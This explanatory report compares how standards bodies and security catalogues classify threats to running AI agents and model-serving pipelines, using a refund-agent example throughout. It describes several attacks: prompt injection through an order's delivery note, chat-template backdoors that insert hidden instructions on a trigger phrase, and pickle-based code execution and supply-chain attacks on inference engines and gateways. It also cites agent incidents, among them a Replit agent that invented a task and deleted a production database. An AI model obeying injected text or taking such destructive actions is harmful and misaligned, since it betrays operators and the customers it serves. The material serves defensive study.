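# How standards bodies catalogue threats and failures in running AI agents and model-serving pipelines

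## What can go wrong when an AI system runs, and how is it written down?

A threat catalogue for AI is a public list of ways an attacker can abuse an AI system in everyday use, or the system can fail without an attacker. Each entry has an identifier, a description, some evidence and usually advice on prevention. Security teams use catalogues to decide what to test, and auditors use them to decide what to ask. Someone who finds a new problem can look there for an established name. Official standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publish some of this material. Much of the rest comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research company, and OWASP, a non-profit community of software security volunteers. Neither is an official standards body, but many companies treat their lists as standards.

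The practice of cataloguing failures comes from ordinary software. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of flaw that recur in software and hardware, turned 20 in September 2026. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced a month later, lists 956 types. AI products add a language model, a component that nobody programmed line by line, and increasingly give it permission to do things such as read files, send email and pay people.

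### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has handed its customer service to an agent. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and see the results. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that people check on such a system far less often than it acts. The shop's agent can look up orders and refund up to €500 without asking anyone. A customer who bought a €40 kettle and a €400 coffee machine in one order wants a refund for the kettle because it arrived cracked.

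1. The shop's agent software takes the customer's message and bundles it with the conversation so far, the shop's standing instructions and a description of each tool. It sends the bundle to a gateway, a server that routes requests among model providers and handles limits, retries and failover (the switch to another provider when one is down).
2. Prompt assembly turns the bundle into a single sequence of text, with markers between the shop's instructions and the customer's words. Part of this work may happen before the gateway, in the shop's own software. Either way the model ends up with one long text, and it has only the markers and its training to go by in telling which parts carry authority.
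3. The inference engine, the program that loads the model files and runs them, produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Here the answer is a tool call, a structured request to look up the order. The model itself has looked up nothing yet.
4. Filters check the output, and the gateway passes it back, often in small pieces as the engine produces them. Output handling joins the pieces and reads off the tool's name and its arguments, in this case the order number.
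5. The tool executor, a part of the agent software, queries the order database and adds the tool result to the conversation history.
6. On the next turn the agent software sends the whole history, now longer, through the pipeline again. With both prices in front of it, the model writes a second tool call: refund €40 on this order. The executor passes that to the payment service, the confirmation goes into the history, and on a third pass the model writes the customer a reply. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

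The serving pipeline is everything between a request and the model's answer, from the gateway to output handling. Processing one small refund uses it three times.

### One wrong refund, three causes

Now suppose the shop's accounts show €400 for the kettle.

The order record may contain a free-text delivery note in which someone has written what looks like an instruction from the shop to refund the most expensive item. In that case, the lookup tool returned the note as data and the model followed it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions separate from content. The gateway, the engine and the executor all worked as intended, and the call that reached the payment service was well formed.

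Another possibility is that the model wrote €40 and the software damaged the request on its way back. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a real bug like this in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. When a model makes several tool calls at once, each piece of the output carries an index number that tells the receiver which call it belongs to. LiteLLM restarted the count with every piece, so every piece arrived with index 0 and the receiver joined the arguments of separate calls into one string. That string was not valid JSON, the format such arguments use, so a strict refund tool would have rejected it. The shop would have refunded €400 only if the agent software had repaired the string by guesswork, keeping the order number from one call and the amount from another.

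*FailureAtlas* also describes a failure in which parts of one conversation leak into another. In their own tests, Pandey and Singh ran a proxy that kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store. With 5 sessions running at once, nearly every conversation kept its context when the proxy switched providers. With 100, their measure of continuity fell to about 28% because fragments of one conversation turned up in another. Every request in the test still returned the success code. An agent that receives such fragments can reason correctly from another customer's facts and then write a valid call for the wrong amount.

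The remaining possibility involves no attack and no bug. Someone at the shop wanted livelier replies and raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The engine gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and at temperature T it picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model scores "40" 5 points higher than "400" and no other candidate matters. At a temperature of 1, it writes 400 about once in 150 refunds. At 1.5 it does so about once in 29, and at 0.2 about once in 72 billion. The scores are invented, but the temperatures come from MITRE's *CWE-1434*, the entry for badly set inference parameters. Its worked example is a coding assistant with a default temperature of 1. Setting it to 1.5 is the mistake, and setting it to 0.2 is the fix. MITRE adds that nobody can determine the best temperature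 in advance, so anyone who changes it has to test again.

### Words for the parts

Different causes produce the same entry in the accounts, so the vocabulary has to distinguish those causes fairly strictly.

A weakness is a type of flaw. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* includes CWE-1427, which is building prompts so that the model cannot distinguish the developer's directives from outside text. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one product, such as the way one release of a shop's agent copies delivery notes into the prompt. The same weakness will turn up in other companies' agents even after the shop fixes its own.

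A threat vector is a route an adversary can use to harm a system or cause harm through it, here the delivery note. IBM's *What is an attack vector?* treats the term as another name for an attack vector, a path that hackers use to get in. "Threat" by itself is much broader. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* includes any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, for example by modifying information without authorisation. A proxy that mixes up conversations could count as a threat in that sense, but there is no threat vector until somebody learns to trigger the mix-up on purpose.

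Engineers defined "failure mode" long before AI agents existed. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the software example of a timeout that fires too early. The definition leaves out who or what was to blame. By this definition, "the refund tool receives an amount that the model did not write" is a failure mode. The gateway's faulty counter is one mechanism behind it, and an intruder who rewrites the message in transit would be another.

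An incident is an event in which a threat or failure took effect, such as the €400 leaving the account. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates much AI policy, uses "AI incident" only for events, including malfunctions, that lead to actual harm, and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" (OECD, *Name it to tame it*). NIST's glossary definition of *security incident* also covers events that only potentially jeopardise a system or its information. So if a clerk spots the €400 payment and stops it, the shop may have an incident under NIST's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. Anyone comparing incident counts from two sources first has to check whether each one includes near misses.

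### Why training data and model weights are not enough

Older work on AI security paid a lot of attention to problems that arise before deployment: poisoned training data, and stolen or altered weights (the numbers that training produces). Entries on those subjects would not have helped the shop, because in each of the three cases the training data can be clean and the weights can be identical to the file the developer released. Pandey and Singh make the same point about benchmarks. In their two silent failures, during which ordinary monitoring reports success, the model worked correctly, so no test of the model alone would have found the fault.

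*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes and concludes that they are failures of systems, not of models. That seems too strong for the whole list, since Vinay places five of them, including hallucination, inside the model. The conclusion does fit others, such as a tool whose interface changes without notice, or a refund that follows the instructions but breaks the shop's business rules. Similarly, 13 of the 17 weaknesses in the April 2026 edition of MITRE's AI view are ordinary software flaws, such as a missing authorisation check, that also occur in products without AI. These flaws are in the code around the model, which differs between deployments even when the weights are identical.

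Running an agent in a loop adds further risks. A person can usually check and correct a false statement from a chatbot, but Syed and colleagues point out that an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. Errors can also return as input. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 production incidents in a single agent system, describes how an upstream error can leak into the model's context and come out as plausible text. If the shop's payment service returned an error page, the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way. The weights and training data would contain no trace of this failure, because the error page did not exist until the system ran.

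### Attack lists and fault lists

A catalogue can cover only attacks by adversaries. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, begins "Adversaries may use their access to an AI agent" and describes what they could do with the agent's tools. That covers the delivery note but not the faulty counter or the raised temperature, because neither involves an adversary. NIST's vocabulary allows a broader scope, since one of the definitions its glossary collects for *threat source* includes technical failure and human error as well as malicious people.

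Lists of faults, by contrast, mostly leave out attacks. None of the five entries in *FailureAtlas* involves an attacker, and only one of Vinay's fifteen failure modes, prompt injection and adversarial inputs, describes a deliberate attack. An engineer who works from such a list will look for a bug in the gateway and perhaps find one, while the attacker puts the same sentence into the delivery notes of another hundred orders.

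A company should use both fault lists and attack lists, but some cases involve both a fault and an attack. In *CWE-1434*, the high temperature makes a coding assistant more likely to recommend a software package that does not exist. An adversary who can guess which names the model tends to invent can publish a malicious package under one of them and wait for somebody to install it. A fault list would end with the invented name and an attack list would begin with the malicious package, so neither would show the link between them, which is what a defender most needs to know. MITRE conceded in its April 2026 notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell apart from the weaknesses beneath them. Some surveys already mix the two. The table of failures in Syed and colleagues includes both an agent that executes an attacker's code and an agent stuck in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended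 requests.

When the shop discovers the €400 problem, nobody there knows which cause is responsible, and the records needed to identify it must already exist. OWASP's *Input threats* suggests logging each tool call's name, arguments, the identity that made the call and whether a person approved it. It separately recommends tracking every change of model version, parameters or prompts. If the shop also logs the text of tool results, an injected sentence would be visible in the order record. A corrupted argument would appear as a difference between what the engine wrote and what the tool received. A changed setting would appear in the change log some time before the odd refunds began.

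### What an entry contains

The table below shows a made-up catalogue entry with a placeholder identifier, but the LiteLLM bug it describes is real.

| Field | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SPECIMEN-01: Tool-call arguments altered between model and tool |
| Scope | Agents whose tool calls pass through a gateway or other software that splits and rejoins the model's output. Covers accidental and deliberate alteration. Excludes cases in which the model itself wrote the wrong value. |
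| Mechanism | Software on the return path loses track of which piece of output belongs to which call, or an intruder there changes a piece. The tool then receives arguments that the model never wrote. |
| Evidence | One public bug report with a merged fix; Pandey and Singh reproduced the fault from captured data. Their example calls concern files, not payments, and involve no attacker. Evidence for the deliberate form: none cited. |
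| Detection | Log the arguments as the engine wrote them and as the tool received them, and compare. Status codes do not help, because the responses report success. |
| Mitigation | Keep one running count of calls across the whole response. Reject malformed arguments instead of repairing them. Ask a person to approve large payments. |
| Related entries | CWE-1427 (prompt injection) and CWE-1434 (badly set inference parameters), which can produce the same wrong payment by other means. |

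The scope field matters most in the specimen entry. Without its last sentence, the entry would also cover prompt injection and the temperature case, and anyone counting reports under it would be counting three different problems. Real entries often include more detail. *CWE-1434* also records the consequences of the weakness, the stages at which it can be introduced (during the build, at installation or with a later update) and a grade for each detection method, in this case only "Moderate".

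MITRE also says it knows of no clear example of the weakness in CVE, the public register of individual vulnerabilities, and suggests two possible reasons. People who report a vulnerability may describe the harm, such as malicious code that ran, but not the setting that led to it, or they may have had no access to the configuration. In the shop's case, such a report would describe the agent's €400 payout for a kettle without linking it to the temperature setting.

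## Who keeps catalogues of these threats, and what does each leave out?

The shop that refunded €400 for a kettle could look for its problem in about ten public catalogues and standards, and it would get a different answer from each. They differ in who keeps them, their rule for what gets in, and their unit, meaning what a single entry describes. These differences explain most of the gaps in them. An entry in MITRE's ATLAS describes something an adversary does, an entry in an OWASP Top 10 describes a risk, and an entry in CWE describes a type of flaw. The official standards list both threats and things an organisation has to do.

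### MITRE ATLAS: what an adversary does

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on systems that use AI. A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific way. The layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. ATLAS also contains step-by-step case studies of particular attacks.

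An analyst using ATLAS would break the kettle fraud into such steps. Somebody puts text in a field the agent will read, the text works as a prompt injection, and the injected instruction makes the agent call the refund tool. Only the last step falls under the AI Agent Tool Invocation entry. The breakdown is useful because the shop can stop the attack at any step, for instance by limiting who can write delivery notes or by lowering the amount the agent can refund on its own.

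The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. That release introduced techniques aimed at agents, which MITRE developed with Zenity, which sells security for agents. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, lists 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies for a later version. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques already totalled 112 in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase of joint work with companies that ended in April 2026 produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

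ATLAS cannot cover the raised temperature setting, however many entries MITRE adds, because its tactics describe hostile aims and the employee who made the change had none. If an intruder had raised the temperature to make the agent unreliable, the change could qualify, and ATLAS does include techniques that involve an agent's configuration.

The running system would look the same in both cases, so a shop that doesn't know who changed the setting cannot tell whether ATLAS applies. The shop could also test its defences against every technique in the catalogue, pass, and keep issuing wrong refunds with the temperature still set to 1.5.

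### The two OWASP lists: the model as component and as actor

OWASP catalogues risks, which are a looser unit than techniques because one entry can combine an attack, the flaw that lets it succeed and the damage that results. OWASP keeps one list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents.

The boundary between the two lists became explicit only in August 2026, with the new edition of the language-model list. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that list covers a model that works as a component inside an application. The agentic list covers a model that can act, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. If the shop's model only drafted replies for a clerk to read, the shop would start with the language-model list. Once the model can send refunds, the shop also needs the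 agentic list. The language-model list still applies, because an agent contains a model that processes text and produces output.

OWASP (2025) published the agentic list on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The one-line descriptions in the table below condense those in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) and in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders. The examples come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published when the list came out. One example mentions MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside tools.

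| Identifier | Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces the goal it was working towards. | EchoLeak: hidden instructions made an office assistant send out private data |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, often within its permissions. | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
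| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks credentials that open more than its task needs. | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, prompt, model or partner agent while it runs. | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without proper isolation or review. | Auto-GPT ran commands from an attacker's web page |
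| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in the agent's memory or documents steers later tasks. | Attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages that somebody forged, altered or replayed. | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents and grows. | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve a harmful action because the agent sounds sure of it. | None |
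| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts harmfully while it appears to work normally. | An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. Searching for a risk by identifier is more reliable than searching by name, because the names vary. OWASP (2025) called the top risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking" when it announced the list, and Sotiropoulos's slides give two different names for ASI06.

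The agentic list includes accidents, which ATLAS excludes by design. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI08, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, possibly because it hallucinated, and other agents trust the alert and shut down parts of the network. In the Replit case, according to the same account, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and carried it out. Neither case requires an attacker, so the shop's temperature change would not be excluded for lacking one.

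It is not on the list because none of the ten risks concerns settings. Sotiropoulos does mention "behavioural drift" as a possible cause of ASI10, but that is a change in what the agent does. An agent's behaviour can drift while every setting stays as approved, for example because its memory fills up with bad examples. Someone can also change a setting without anyone seeing a difference in behaviour until an unusual order comes in.

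The gateway's faulty counter is just as hard to classify. ASI07 covers messages between agents, while the counter damaged a message between a model and its own tool. ASI04 covers poisoned and fake components, but the shop's copy of LiteLLM was genuine and had a bug.

The language-model list of 2026 contains, in order:

1. Prompt Injection
2. Sensitive Information Disclosure
3. Excessive Agency
4. Supply Chain
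5. Data and Model Poisoning
6. Unbounded Consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden Context Exposure
9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses
10. Improper Output Handling

OWASP set this order by combining an expert vote with incident records. Excessive Agency is the entry closest to the shop's refund tool, and it refers readers to the agentic list for cases where the model acts on its own. Hidden Context Exposure replaced an entry on leaked system prompts and covers everything in the model's context that the user does not see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy texts. It is about people reading that material, so it does not cover an employee who edits it by mistake.

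Improper Output Handling might cover part of the LiteLLM case. Sotiropoulos summarises the 2025 version as inadequate validation of a model's output before other software uses it. Agent software that receives a garbled string and repairs it by guesswork fits that description fairly well. The description does not cover the counter that garbled the string, because that fault was in the transport.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and failure modes

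CWE comes closer than the other catalogues to covering all three of the shop's possible causes. CWE-1427 covers the injected delivery note, CWE-1434 covers the badly set temperature, and one of CWE's general entries on programming errors would probably fit the counter. CWE is this broad because it lists flaws, which can exist before anybody exploits them, so MITRE does not have to ask who caused them or why.

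CWE-1434 describes a bad value, so it can miss configuration drift, which is a difference between two values. Suppose a shop tested and approved its agent at a temperature of 0.2, and somebody later set it to 0.7. Many applications run well at 0.7, so an auditor who looked only at the current setting might find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to compare it with the approved value to see the problem, and a catalogue of bad values doesn't include that step.

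CVE is narrower because each record covers one vulnerability in one product. When a flaw in a gateway release gets a CVE record, every company that runs the release can look it up. CVE leaves out a problem caused by a setting that one company changed on its own server, because the problem affects only that company and the release itself isn't faulty. A bug can also stay out of CVE because its finder reports it as an ordinary defect and nobody thinks of it as a security matter.

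Two other documents mainly supply vocabulary. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goal and knowledge of the system, so, like ATLAS, it starts from an adversary. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems includes safety failures as well as security failures, so it can cover more harms that involve no attacker. It is not wholly independent of OWASP's work, because it refers to OWASP's earlier guide to agentic threats, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out.

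### What makes a standard official

OWASP (2026) announced the donation of a document called the Agent Control Standard, which it said extends its guidance towards controls on running agents. Despite its name, the document is not a standard in the sense that ISO or ETSI uses the word. A community like OWASP can publish whatever its contributors agree on, usually free of charge, and a company that ignores the document breaks no rule unless a contract or regulator refers to it.

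CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, have members from 34 countries. These members comment on a draft during a formal stage called the enquiry. If the draft becomes a European standard, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. Companies can still choose whether to follow it, but they have a much stronger reason to do so if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, because a product that conforms is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

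NIST is a government agency and can publish guidance without a vote of national members, but most of that guidance does not bind private companies. The global body for this subject is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the international organisations for general and electrical standards.

The formal process gives more people a right to object, but it takes longer. The joint committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090, its guidance on threats to AI systems, in 2022 and published it in October 2026. OWASP's agentic initiative released its first threat guide in February 2025 and had published a Top 10 by that December.

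### Four formal documents

#### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest of the formal documents to a threat catalogue. The consultancy IsecT (2026) reports in *ISO/IEC 27090* that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection and output injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and reduce it. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they endanger.

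IsecT also observes that the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks and largely disregards design flaws, bugs and threats from inside the organisation. For the shop, that leaves out the faulty counter, the raised temperature and perhaps a dishonest employee who writes the delivery note. The standard is guidance, so a company can use it to decide what to protect, but it contains no requirements to pass or fail.

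#### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard contains 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, with numbered provisions under each. A provision with "shall" is a requirement and one with "should" is a recommendation.

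For configuration drift, developers and operators *shall* manage the security risks that arise whenever someone introduces or updates a setting, but an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration is only something developers *should* keep. A separate provision requires an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, but it does not mention settings such as temperature. The shop could analyse every change it knows about, meet these requirements, and still have no record of who raised the temperature, unless the change appeared in its general log of user actions.

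ETSI requires operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs. For an agent that issues refunds, this would justify a low refund limit. It would not be enough to determine whether a particular €400 refund was legitimate, because the agent does need permission to make refunds. ETSI defines neither agents nor tool calls.

To help detect tampering, developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The shop can use the hash to check that its model file is the one the developer released. In the LiteLLM case, the file would pass this check because it was unchanged.

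#### The CEN-CENELEC draft for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are drafting *prEN 18282* to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. The draft entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the draft can also apply to systems outside that class.

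Most of the draft's measures concern data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that fool a model, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each, it sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. One shorter clause covers threats to generative AI, which includes language models.

The draft defines configuration more clearly than any of the other documents. Its definition covers parameters, system prompts, and execution and integration settings, as long as they influence the model's behaviour, so it includes the shop's temperature setting. Under the draft, a weakness in a model's configuration can also be a model flaw, and such flaws exist whether or not anyone attacks the model.

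The draft's aim is narrower than this vocabulary, because it defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against malicious third parties. The employee who changed the temperature was neither malicious nor a third party. The setting would matter under the draft if an attacker could exploit it, but probably not if it only produced wrong refunds. The draft also leaves conventional security of the surrounding infrastructure to other standards, so a company that wants to protect its gateway will need those too.

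#### NIST's control overlays

NIST's contribution for agents is the least complete of the four. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards such as access limits and logging. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. To make one, NIST selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them.

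NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. The title dates from 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project because an executive order had told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The overlays still concern ordinary AI systems. By that date NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but had listed no draft overlay for agents.

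### How community work reaches formal standards

The communities and the official bodies overlap more than their procedures suggest. OWASP's AI Exchange, an open guide to AI threats and controls, is the clearest case. In EN 304 223, ETSI lists sources at the head of 11 of the 13 principles, citing the AI Exchange for 10 and ATLAS's mitigations for five. ETSI classes all of these as informative references, so an organisation can conform to the standard without consulting them. The citations don't show how much of the standard's wording came from the Exchange.

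People also carry material between these bodies. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agentic work, wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI security, and the guide later became part of ETSI's work on the subject. Representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, helped review OWASP's agentic list. Formal bodies also borrow from each other. CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

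Several of these catalogues share some of the same contributors and source texts, which keeps their terms fairly consistent and makes it easier to write a crosswalk, a table that maps one catalogue's entries to another's. The 2026 edition of OWASP's language-model list has a crosswalk covering nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE. But because of this overlap, if prompt injection appears in five catalogues, that is weaker evidence of its importance than five independent judgements would be. A subject that the early documents missed can also easily be missing from the later ones.

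### The three categories compared

The table at the end of this section compares how the catalogues cover tampering with the serving pipeline, unauthorised tool use and configuration drift. "Named" means that at least one entry or provision is mainly about the category. "Partly covered" means that the text covers some cases or one of the causes. "Absent" means that neither the entries nor the scope covers it. The marks for ISO/IEC 27090 are based on IsecT's summary, and those for OWASP's language-model list on Invicti's. The table omits CVE because it records individual vulnerabilities, and NIST's agent overlays because no draft exists.

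The catalogues cover unauthorised tool use best, with a named entry in three of them. People notice this problem first in an agent because a wrong payment or a deleted database harms someone. Every catalogue covers some pipeline tampering, mostly cases where somebody installs a bad component. There is much less coverage of the path a response takes back from the engine to the tool.

No catalogue lists configuration drift by name. Attack lists exclude its usual cause, an ordinary, authorised change, and weakness lists describe bad settings but not departures from approved ones. Requirements such as ETSI's come closer to covering it because they can oblige an organisation to review and record changes whether or not an attacker was involved.

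Conventional security standards have long covered configuration management. SP 800-53 has a family of controls for it, including an approved baseline and a process for changing that baseline. A company could already apply these controls to an agent's prompts, temperature and tool permissions, but someone who read only the AI catalogues might never learn about them.

| Catalogue and unit | Pipeline tampering | Unauthorised tool use | Configuration drift |
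|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS: adversary techniques | **Partly covered.** A technique for compromising the AI supply chain covers tampered components. | **Named.** AI Agent Tool Invocation. | **Partly covered.** Some techniques involve an agent's configuration, but only when an adversary acts. |
| OWASP agentic Top 10: risks | **Partly covered.** ASI04 covers poisoned components and ASI07 altered messages between agents. | **Named.** ASI02 covers harmful use of tools and ASI03 excess access. | **Absent.** ASI10 can involve drift in behaviour, but no entry concerns settings. |
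| OWASP language-model Top 10 (2026): risks | **Partly covered.** Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning cover what goes into the pipeline. | **Named.** Excessive Agency, with a reference to the agentic list. | **Absent.** Hidden Context Exposure covers leaks of instructions, not changes to them. |
| MITRE CWE: types of flaw | **Partly covered.** General entries, such as CWE-353 on missing integrity checks, apply to any software. | **Partly covered.** Missing authorisation checks and CWE-1427, on prompt injection, are routes to it. | **Partly covered.** CWE-1434 covers a bad inference setting, not a departure from the approved one. |
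| ISO/IEC 27090: threats | **Partly covered.** Model poisoning and output injection. | **Partly covered.** Prompt injection, one route to it. | **Absent.** The threats are deliberate attacks. |
| ETSI EN 304 223: requirements | **Partly covered.** Hashes verify model components, and access controls protect processing pipelines. | **Partly covered.** Permissions must not exceed what the system needs. | **Partly covered.** Risk review of changed settings is required, a log of changes only recommended. |
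| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282: requirements (draft) | **Partly covered.** Model poisoning is included, conventional infrastructure security is not. | **Partly covered.** The definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection. | **Partly covered.** Weaknesses in configuration count if an attacker can exploit them. |

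## How can a model-serving pipeline be tampered with?

Tampering with a serving pipeline means deliberately changing its files, its software or the messages that pass through it. Unlike a prompt injection, tampering can leave no trace in the shop's order record, because it changes the system around the model.

Suppose the shop now runs its agent on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An adversary who wants €400 for a €40 kettle could interfere at several points in the pipeline, and a check that works at one point often misses a change at the next.

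### Model files and the templates packaged with them

Besides the weights, a downloaded model usually contains configuration files, a tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and a chat template, which is a small program that assembles the prompt.

An attacker can alter the weights so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs, or hide code in the model file so that it runs as soon as a server loads the file. Hidden code is the more familiar problem. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and that more were still turning up a year later. The files exploited pickle, a Python storage format that can run code while it unpacks an object.

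Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to a model's chat template without changing the model's weights. The engine runs the template on every request, and the added lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's instructions. Otherwise, the template's output is the same as it was before the change.

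Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% across 18 models when the trigger was present, but Fogel and colleagues measured no loss without it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower Qwen figure to side effects of how that model reasons, not to refusals. Models that followed instructions better were generally easier to exploit.

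For the shop, the trigger could be an ordinary phrase like "arrived cracked". Its acceptance tests would pass unless one of them contained those words. A filter for prompt injection would also miss the attack, because it inspects the customer's message, which doesn't contain the instruction. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and a template is plain text with ordinary program logic.

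Comparing the template with the developer's original would reveal the added lines. Many companies edit templates for good reasons, however, so this comparison produces too many false alarms for a site that hosts more than a million such files. False alarms are much less of a problem for a company that downloaded one model and can read one list of differences.

### The inference engine and its dependencies

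An attacker who can run code on the engine's server can read every prompt, rewrite answers or switch off filters. The attacker can also steal customer data without changing the answers, so nothing in the output would look odd.

In November 2025, the security company Oligo disclosed that several inference engines shared a serious flaw (The Hacker News, 2025). Large engines run as several processes that send each other messages. The affected engines unpacked these messages with pickle without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on the server.

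Oligo Security had first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then found nearly identical code elsewhere. Developers had copied it from project to project. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular engine, opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, another one. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ and listed these responses:

| Software | Vulnerability record | Response at the time of the report |
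|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with a safe format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer, safe version of its engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check that messages come from a trusted sender |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with a safe format |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
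| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (research software) | None listed | No fix |

Oligo demonstrated the attack on the NVIDIA and Modular products. It also found thousands of open connection points of the same general type on the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. It named no victim, so its findings are good evidence that the vulnerability is widespread but don't show that an incident has occurred.

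Many companies look for such problems with a scanner that compares their installed software with CVE records. A scanner would have flagged the old vLLM engine but missed SGLang, which had no matching record even though its code was nearly the same. Blocking outside access to the engine's internal ports would have protected users of either engine, even if they didn't know about the flaw.

### The gateway, whether the shop runs it or rents it

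LiteLLM, the gateway with the faulty counter, was attacked on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in building LiteLLM's releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from each machine it ran on and sent them to the attackers.

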